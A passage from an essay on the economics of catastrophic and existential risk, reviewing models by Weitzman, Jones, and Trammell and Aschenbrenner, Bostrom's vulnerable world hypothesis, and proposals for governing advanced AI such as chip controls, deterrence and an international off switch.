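Weitzman (2008) reached a far more extreme result, the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It concerns risks with "fat tails", meaning that disasters become rarer only slowly as they become worse. Nobody has seen enough catastrophes to know how bad the worst could be. He argues that allowing for this ignorance makes the tail fatter, even after people have learned what they can from the evidence.

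Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. In one standard formula, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Suppose a catastrophe might halve everyone's consumption, halve it again, and so on, with each further halving half as likely as the last. Because a dollar becomes four times as valuable at each step, each step adds twice as much as the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. The total is infinite, so people should be willing to give up almost anything now to have a little more in the worst cases. If each further halving were instead one-eighth as likely as the last, each step would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite.

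The economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions that many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. The infinity also disappears if there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be. For example, if the worst case is the death of eight billion people and each life is worth $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $80 billion. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad would reject that limit.

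In one of several papers answering Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) writes that he is far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Those ideas don't require an infinite result. Someone can believe that the worst cases should dominate climate policy, or AI policy, without believing that society should pay any price to avoid them.

Even if the theorem is right, an owner's willingness to pay any sum for an air filter doesn't make the filter cost more. The theorem also doesn't favour filters over other measures. The same reasoning would justify spending everything on stopping asteroids, or on inspecting laboratories, and nobody can spend all their money on each. If the filters left even part of the fat tail in place, the expected loss might be infinite both before and after a government bought them, in which case a standard cost-benefit analysis couldn't show any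 improvement.

### A share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) avoids infinities by valuing only the lives of people already alive. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans cut economic activity by about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high.

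In his model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, and they choose how much to spend beforehand on reducing it. If *s* is the share of GDP they should spend, then:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1 per cent for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

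The more detailed version of the model assumes a 1 per cent risk at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
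| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

As in the company's case, the best amount to spend is lower when protection works either badly or very well. Jones also runs the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

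These percentages seem too high for Jones's own inputs. He calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk in the baseline case would be worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP, and it would eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to measure the value of life in units of one year's consumption but count the ten years of spending as one.

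With all ten years included, the baseline assumptions justify spending only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. They justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year at a 5 per cent risk, and 15.8 per cent at a 10 per cent risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so a very large budget might still be right. But a 1 per cent risk would justify one only if spending worked much better than in his baseline, or if people also valued future generations.

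As with the company, the best budget still leaves some risk. In the baseline case, people who spend 15.8 per cent of GDP still face a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction.

### Can a growing economy buy safety?

A single danger at the end of a decade is very different from one that returns every year while technology keeps improving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether a society facing recurring danger can survive indefinitely. In their main model, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year is proportional to:

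*A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

*A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share *x* of that amount and give up the rest for safety. The exponent *α* measures how quickly technology adds to the danger, and *β* measures how quickly giving up consumption reduces it.

Suppose technology doubles what the economy can produce, but people keep their consumption the same and use all the extra output for safety. Then *x* halves. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, the technology doubles the yearly risk but the safety spending divides it by four, so the risk halves overall. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the technology multiplies the risk by four and the safety spending only halves it, so the risk doubles even though all the extra output goes to safety.

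A growing economy can therefore buy its way towards safety only if *β* is greater than *α*. If it isn't, people can keep lowering the risk only by consuming less and less, until they have nothing left. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard this as another way of destroying civilisation. If *α* and *β* are equal, holding consumption steady only stops the risk from rising, but long-run survival requires the yearly risk to keep falling.

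This is the closest counterpart in economics to the claim that the cost of defence outgrows any budget. It is a version of the first sense of "unbounded", in which the cost of safety grows without limit as dangerous technology improves, but here the cost also grows faster than the economy. If it didn't, spending could grow without limit and still be affordable. In an example with *α* at 1, *β* at 2 and economic growth of 2 per cent a year, the share of output given up for safety eventually approaches 100 per cent. Consumption still grows by about 0.8 per cent a year, because people keep a shrinking share of a much larger total.

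They also have to be willing to make that sacrifice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a government balancing consumption against safety will cut the risk fast enough only if extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer (*γ* > 1 in their notation). At first people are poor enough to accept dangerous technology for the sake of higher living standards. Later they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they spend more on safety, and the risk falls after its initial rise. In the example, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the pattern clear, so this isn't a forecast.

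They conclude that faster growth can make survival more likely, because it shortens the dangerous period. If danger comes partly from the speed of invention, as Aaron Scher fears, the condition for survival is stricter. *β* must exceed *α* plus another exponent, *ζ*, which measures how strongly the risk depends on that speed.

The model assumes that one government chooses wisely for everybody. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, the commenter Carl objects that countries, however rich, may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result about faster growth.

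Their idea of safety is also much broader than passive defence. It includes banning dangerous production methods, which is prevention, and detecting pandemics early. So someone could think passive defence is hopeless without thinking all safety spending is, because *β* could be too low for shelters and filters alone but high enough once bans are included.

The exact formula matters less than the comparison between danger and safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that other formulas may replace it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner get similar results from a wider class of formulas. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main formula, enough sacrifice can bring the yearly risk as close to zero as people want. If spending could not reduce half the risk, as in Jones's baseline, and that risk recurred every year, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

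### How much safety a dollar buys

To turn these models into a budget, you have to know how far each extra dollar reduces the risk, and nobody has measured this for an existential catastrophe. A school that installs air filters can count how many fewer children catch colds, but it can't measure how much the filters reduce the risk of extinction. Jones tries values from 0 to 99 per cent for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying that he can't tell anyone exactly what the right number is.

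Guesses about how far spending would reduce the risk differ widely. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. It estimates that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent to at most 1.75 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would take about 0.064 per cent of the world's consumption and reduce the risk by at least 5.4 per cent. In Jones's baseline, the same share of income would reduce the risk by only about 0.2 per cent, so the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 24. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in what is being estimated, because Shulman and Thornley include nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and assume that the money goes to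 well-chosen projects.

If their estimate is right, *β* is at least 87, compared with 2 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. A higher *β* favours defence, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the calculation doesn't show that their formula holds in general. It describes what spending the first 0.064 per cent of consumption would achieve, whereas long-run survival in their model depends on what safety spending achieves when people already give up most of what they produce. They also haven't measured *α*, which they set at 1 in the example, so nobody knows how large *β* has to be.

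## From costly defence to institutions designed in advance

Because no government can be sure that its budget for defence is large enough, some people conclude that societies should depend less on surviving attacks and more on preventing them, and should start preparing now. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Some attacks would cost more to withstand than a society can pay in the time it has.
2. As technology improves, more people, states or AI systems will be able to carry out those attacks.
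3. Societies therefore need attempts to be fewer, or to come later.
4. The institutions that could achieve this take years to build.
5. So people should design them now.

The argument doesn't need the cost of defence to be infinite, but each step needs its own support.

### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

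In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states now have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep the secret without telling them what it was. If the US government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have tried to work out why. No modern economy could do without metal, and old glass would have lain around for years. Sooner or later, some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon their cities, give up electricity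 and glass, and live under strict surveillance. In his pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can still build a bomb.

Bostrom thinks this danger would end once people could afford to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable for as long as it has the technology. The cost of defence therefore determines how long a society has to rely on prevention.

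His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

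- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". They make easy-to-build nuclear bombs so dangerous, but with other technologies ordinary motives could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Two rivals might each be tempted to strike first, as in Jervis's example of unprotected missiles. (Hidden submarines reduced this temptation during the Cold War, so hiding a weapon can be valuable passive defence.) Billions of people might each do something slightly harmful for a small gain, as with carbon emissions if the climate were several times more sensitive. Or a technology might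 cause an unforeseen disaster.

Bostrom doubts that improving people's motives would help much. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose there are 100,000 would-be destroyers, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the total prevents a catastrophe only if more than 50,000 are needed, which has a probability of about 6 per cent.

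He also thinks that stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, although slowing the most dangerous research could buy time. That leaves two general remedies. "Preventive policing" would let states intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. "Global governance" would stop states from using weapons of mass destruction themselves. It would also make every state police its own people, because one country that refused could harbour the person who released a pandemic.

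Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also leaves open whether his remedies would be worth their dangers.

### A friendlier possibility

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. Nielsen sees the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He thinks people's positions on it depend on whether they expect anyone to find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe that governments could hardly control.

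Nielsen used to assume that the world was friendly, but he now has doubts. For instance, the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. He calculates that one large American bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton, while the same amount of energy bought as electricity would cost around $50,000. So the price of energy is not what keeps most people from having nuclear bombs.

He also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a chemist who managed to light the sand might start a fire that consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants would not suspect the danger until one of them understood the chemistry.

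Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations for his planet, and such examples can't show how likely a recipe for ruin is on Earth. He acknowledges that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology people might invent.

His most useful point for passive defence is that a recipe for ruin depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems respond to it. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Vaccines and filters can therefore turn a black ball grey, if people have them before somebody draws it.

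### Does the argument work?

The first step of the argument requires only that defence against one kind of attack be unaffordable. Mirror bacteria are the clearest candidate, although nobody has made them. For software, the evidence suggests that defenders are short of time more than money.

The claim that more people will be able to attack has better support, at least regarding access to AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that the computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

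Someone with a cheap model would still have to build a weapon, though, and most people who could build one wouldn't want to use it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If one in 10,000 of them could carry out a catastrophic attack, there would be about one such attacker in the world. If AI raised that share to one in ten, there would be 800. But he offers no data for the one-in-a-million figure.

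Readers of an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner disagree about what today's weak security shows. One describes how easily an intruder could contaminate a city's drinking water, and fears that attack is far easier than defence almost everywhere. Another is reassured, reasoning that if terrible attacks are already easy and hardly anyone attempts them, then few people must want to cause mass harm. This is a good reason to expect fewer attacks than a list of vulnerabilities suggests, but it is less reassuring if one attack could be fatal or if the attacker is an AI.

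Even if defence is unaffordable and the number of attackers is growing, prevention isn't necessarily the answer. A society might detect and defeat an attack that it couldn't withstand, or protect enough people to rebuild afterwards, and prevention might be unaffordable too. The argument for prevention must therefore also assume that effort put into prevention would reduce the danger more than the same effort put into defence.

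Bostrom uses the Cold War to show how slowly institutions develop. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and scrapping most of their weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. AI law has also been slow. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

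Governments have sometimes agreed to give up a harmful technology, as when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that such technologies often had only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to companies and armies. (Scher is the same Aaron Scher who debated Boaz Barak. He and Peter Barnett work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the danger of human extinction from AI.)

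If institutions take years to build and a danger may come with only days of warning, the institutions have to be prepared before the danger appears. Bostrom imagines a blogger who explains how anybody could use a recent scientific result to cause mass destruction. A government that started building a surveillance system after reading the post would be far too late.

But designing an institution, building it and using it have very different costs. Drafting a treaty or working out who could legally order a data centre to shut down costs little, even if nobody ever needs the result. Fitting eight billion people with cameras would cost far more. The argument supports the design work much more strongly than it supports putting any institution into operation. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, also call for early work on institutional design.

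### Fewer attempts

Institutions can make defence more affordable by reducing the number of attacks, delaying them, sharing the cost of protecting the weakest places, or removing a dangerous option.

Preventing attacks saves a society more money when extra spending on defence does less to reduce an attacker's chance of success. If that chance falls in inverse proportion to spending, preventing 90 per cent of attempts cuts the defence bill by 90 per cent. If it falls exponentially, the saving is much smaller. In the earlier example, where $1 billion bought a one-in-1,000 standard, the saving would be about $330 million.

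*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes different measures for dealing with terrorists and with states. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, and chips could check which country they were in and stop working if moved without permission. AI companies would also guard their models against theft and block malicious requests.

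Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a form of deterrence between states that they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training data, hack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position. Deterrence wouldn't need a long treaty negotiation, because each government would only have to believe that its rivals would act.

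This kind of deterrence works only if passive defence is too expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage the buried centre. If protection became cheap, a government could pursue a dangerous project without fear of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore favour formal understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

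Barnett and Scher are less confident that the standoff would last. Rivals would need to see each other's projects clearly and be able to sabotage them before they succeeded. That may be possible while training an advanced model takes many thousands of chips, but it could become much harder if training needed fewer.

Friendly AI systems might also intercept attacks, as in Barten and Martin's world with several powerful AIs. These "active shields" would still need institutions, because before an attack governments would have to decide what legal powers the AIs have and who is responsible for their mistakes.

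### More time

If a country needs ten years to install filters in its buildings and a dangerous technology is six years away, delaying the technology by four years could solve the problem.

Barnett and Scher want governments to create an "off switch" for AI: the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous development and use anywhere in the world. They hope governments will eventually use it to impose a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers can justify resuming development. They accept that there isn't enough support for a halt now, and mainly ask governments to preserve the option.

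The switch would work largely through control of computing power. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and few companies can make. The switch could have several settings, so governments could impose a short pause or stop only certain activities. If American companies had a large lead, the United States could pause first and use the time to negotiate. Otherwise, it would probably have to stop at the same time as China.

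Much of this remains undecided. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. Someone would also have to decide when to use the switch, and Barnett and Scher warn that false alarms could be costly.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This objection is weaker against Barnett and Scher's plan, in which governments would build the means of monitoring and enforcement beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say a joint off switch could make the standoff they describe more stable.

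Toner argues against relying on nonproliferation to prevent misuse, because a capability that only the leading companies have today will become cheaper and spread. She calls the time before it spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. Her suggestions include drugs and vaccines that work against many germs, and the capacity to increase production quickly.

This plan requires defenders to be quick, though it doesn't require rivals to stop. One of her readers remarks that "automation isn't automatic", since even defenders with the best AI have to prepare to use it. Another worries that attack might improve faster than defence, in which case the buffer would end before the defences were ready.

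### Paying for the weakest links

A country may leave a laboratory badly guarded because most of the people a theft would endanger live elsewhere. Suppose better security costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the country. The country has no financial reason to pay, although the world would gain ten times the cost. If 20 countries faced equal shares of the harm and split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000 to avoid $5 million of expected harm.

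Nielsen notes that markets provide too little safety for the same reason. He suggests that governments could tax AI companies for the harm their models do to others, including harm from models they release for anyone to download. The money could go to small firms or to the volunteers who repair open-source software. But it is hard to set a tax on harm that hasn't happened yet, and nobody could collect the tax after an existential catastrophe.

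Money also can't help when the state that is the weakest link refuses to cooperate. Bostrom compares a state that won't control its dangerous laboratories, even for respectable reasons such as a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. The global institution he describes could force such a state to comply. A fund would be much easier to create than an institution with that power, and might be enough for countries that are poor but willing to cooperate.

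### Giving up a dangerous option

Bans disrupt the least when nobody depends on what they forbid, as with mirror bacteria. Bostrom suggests something less drastic than a ban for DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order. A few closely monitored companies would provide DNA as a service, and people could no longer buy their own machines. Scientists would still get the DNA they needed, but an attacker would find it harder to make a dangerous sequence unobserved.

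Timing matters here because governments would have little to confiscate if they introduced the rule while few laboratories owned a machine. Once tens of thousands did, governments would have to find the machines, compensate the owners and deal with anyone who had hidden one.

Advanced AI is much harder to give up. Companies and armies expect to gain a great deal from it, and Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would postpone its benefits as well as its dangers. The computers used for it also have many harmless uses, so inspectors would have to work out how people were using them.

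### Prevention can fail too

Prevention is subject to the same arithmetic as defence. Suppose there would be 10,000 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe if nobody prevented any, and a society wants a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century without one. How many attempts prevention can miss depends on how good the society's defences are:

| Attempts that would get past the defences | Attempts that prevention can afford to miss |
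|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 95 |

The weaker defence is, the more reliable prevention has to be, and if defence is hopeless, prevention has to be almost perfect. This is a serious problem for the five-step argument. The table also assumes that prevention and defence fail independently, but a group clever enough to evade the police may be better than average at getting past the filters.

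Supporters of prevention can reply that some measures reduce the number of people able to try. If restricting DNA machines cut the potential attempts from 10,000 a year to ten, the police could miss one attempt in about 9,500 even if the society had no defence, though that is still a demanding standard for any police force.

Looking for rare attackers also leads to false accusations. If 8,000 of the world's eight billion people were would-be attackers, a system that wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse about eight million, or 1,000 for each real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each real attacker. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse at most about one innocent person in 10,000.

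Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and it might pay for itself by reducing crime. At that rate, monitoring the United States alone would cost about $950 billion over 20 years, roughly nine times the $102 billion in the earlier illustration for respirators and cleaner air in commercial buildings. Both figures are rough, and monitoring would also address non-biological attacks, but prevention isn't obviously cheaper than defence.

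### Cheaper models and more people to watch

Controls on AI are likely to become more expensive as models become cheaper to build. At the rate Bernardi and colleagues report for GPT-3, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. Regulators who started by supervising a few large companies might eventually have to supervise small firms and even individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Regulators also cannot rely on a model's built-in safeguards, because small teams can cheaply remove them once they have a copy of the model.

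Bernardi and colleagues therefore urge more "adaptation", which means reducing the harm people can do with a given AI capability once it has spread. For example, a company that expects criminals to use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise the emails, and let only a few of them open sensitive files. Adaptation includes much of passive defence, along with measures such as punishing offenders and compensating victims.

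They don't want adaptation to replace controls on AI, partly because adaptation takes planning too. They attribute the fall in pedestrian deaths on British roads partly to speed limits and safety campaigns. Such rules are also institutions, and they make a defence more effective without making it unnecessary.

Falling costs threaten the off switch as well. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that inspectors may have to monitor more and more computers as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. A halt that covered research into more efficient training could slow this trend, but inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as hardware. The objection is strongest against controls that have to last for ever. A control that works for six years could still be very valuable if people used that time to install defences.

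### The danger of the institutions themselves

A government that can watch everybody can also find and silence its opponents. Bostrom accepts that a surveillance system kept in reserve would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, people might never get rid of it. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and letting officials see only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

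Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects that there are other solutions. But he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as they have today. He notes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to do relatively little harm with that knowledge. He thinks outside oversight, competition and a division of work between bodies with different motives could prevent many of the abuses of past surveillance systems.

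The example of Apple is only partly encouraging, because Apple can't imprison anyone and has to answer to courts. A global police force would have far more power and might answer to nobody. Nielsen hasn't yet worked out how to provide the guarantees, so his proposal is more a research aim than a plan.

Barnett and Scher, relying on their own judgement, rate the risk of a harmful and permanent regime as medium under either an off switch and halt or continued light regulation, and as high if the United States races to dominate AI. They argue that a treaty with the same rules for every country would be harder to abuse than control by one government. They also rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage, since an attack on a data centre could lead to a wider conflict.

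The calculation should include the dangers that a defence creates. Suppose global surveillance would cut the chance of an irreversible attack this century from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, but create a 4 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship. The chance of one or the other would rise to about 6 per cent. Someone who thought extinction much worse than dictatorship might still accept that trade-off, but filters, masks and software repairs don't require it.

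### What governments have built so far

Existing rules are far weaker than most of these proposals. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. The Commission can fine a company or require it to withdraw a model from the European market. The requirements should mainly reduce attempts, by making models harder to steal or misuse. Withdrawal would remove a dangerous option only in Europe, and the Act doesn't apply to military AI.

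Illinois has a law requiring audits of AI developers. Audits can uncover weak safeguards, and fixing those may lead to fewer attempts to cause a catastrophe. The value of an audit therefore depends on whether the developer fixes the problems the auditor finds.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It serves the same purpose as the Illinois law, but it is voluntary, so a company that finds its promises too expensive can drop them. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same weakness in voluntary moratoriums, although the accord commits companies to much less than a moratorium would.

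None of the three creates an international off switch. They might gain some time if a company delays a model to correct a problem, but its competitors could carry on. The three also provide no common fund for protecting the weakest links. The nearest thing to one is OpenAI's six-month subsidy of AI access for defenders, which OpenAI alone is paying for.
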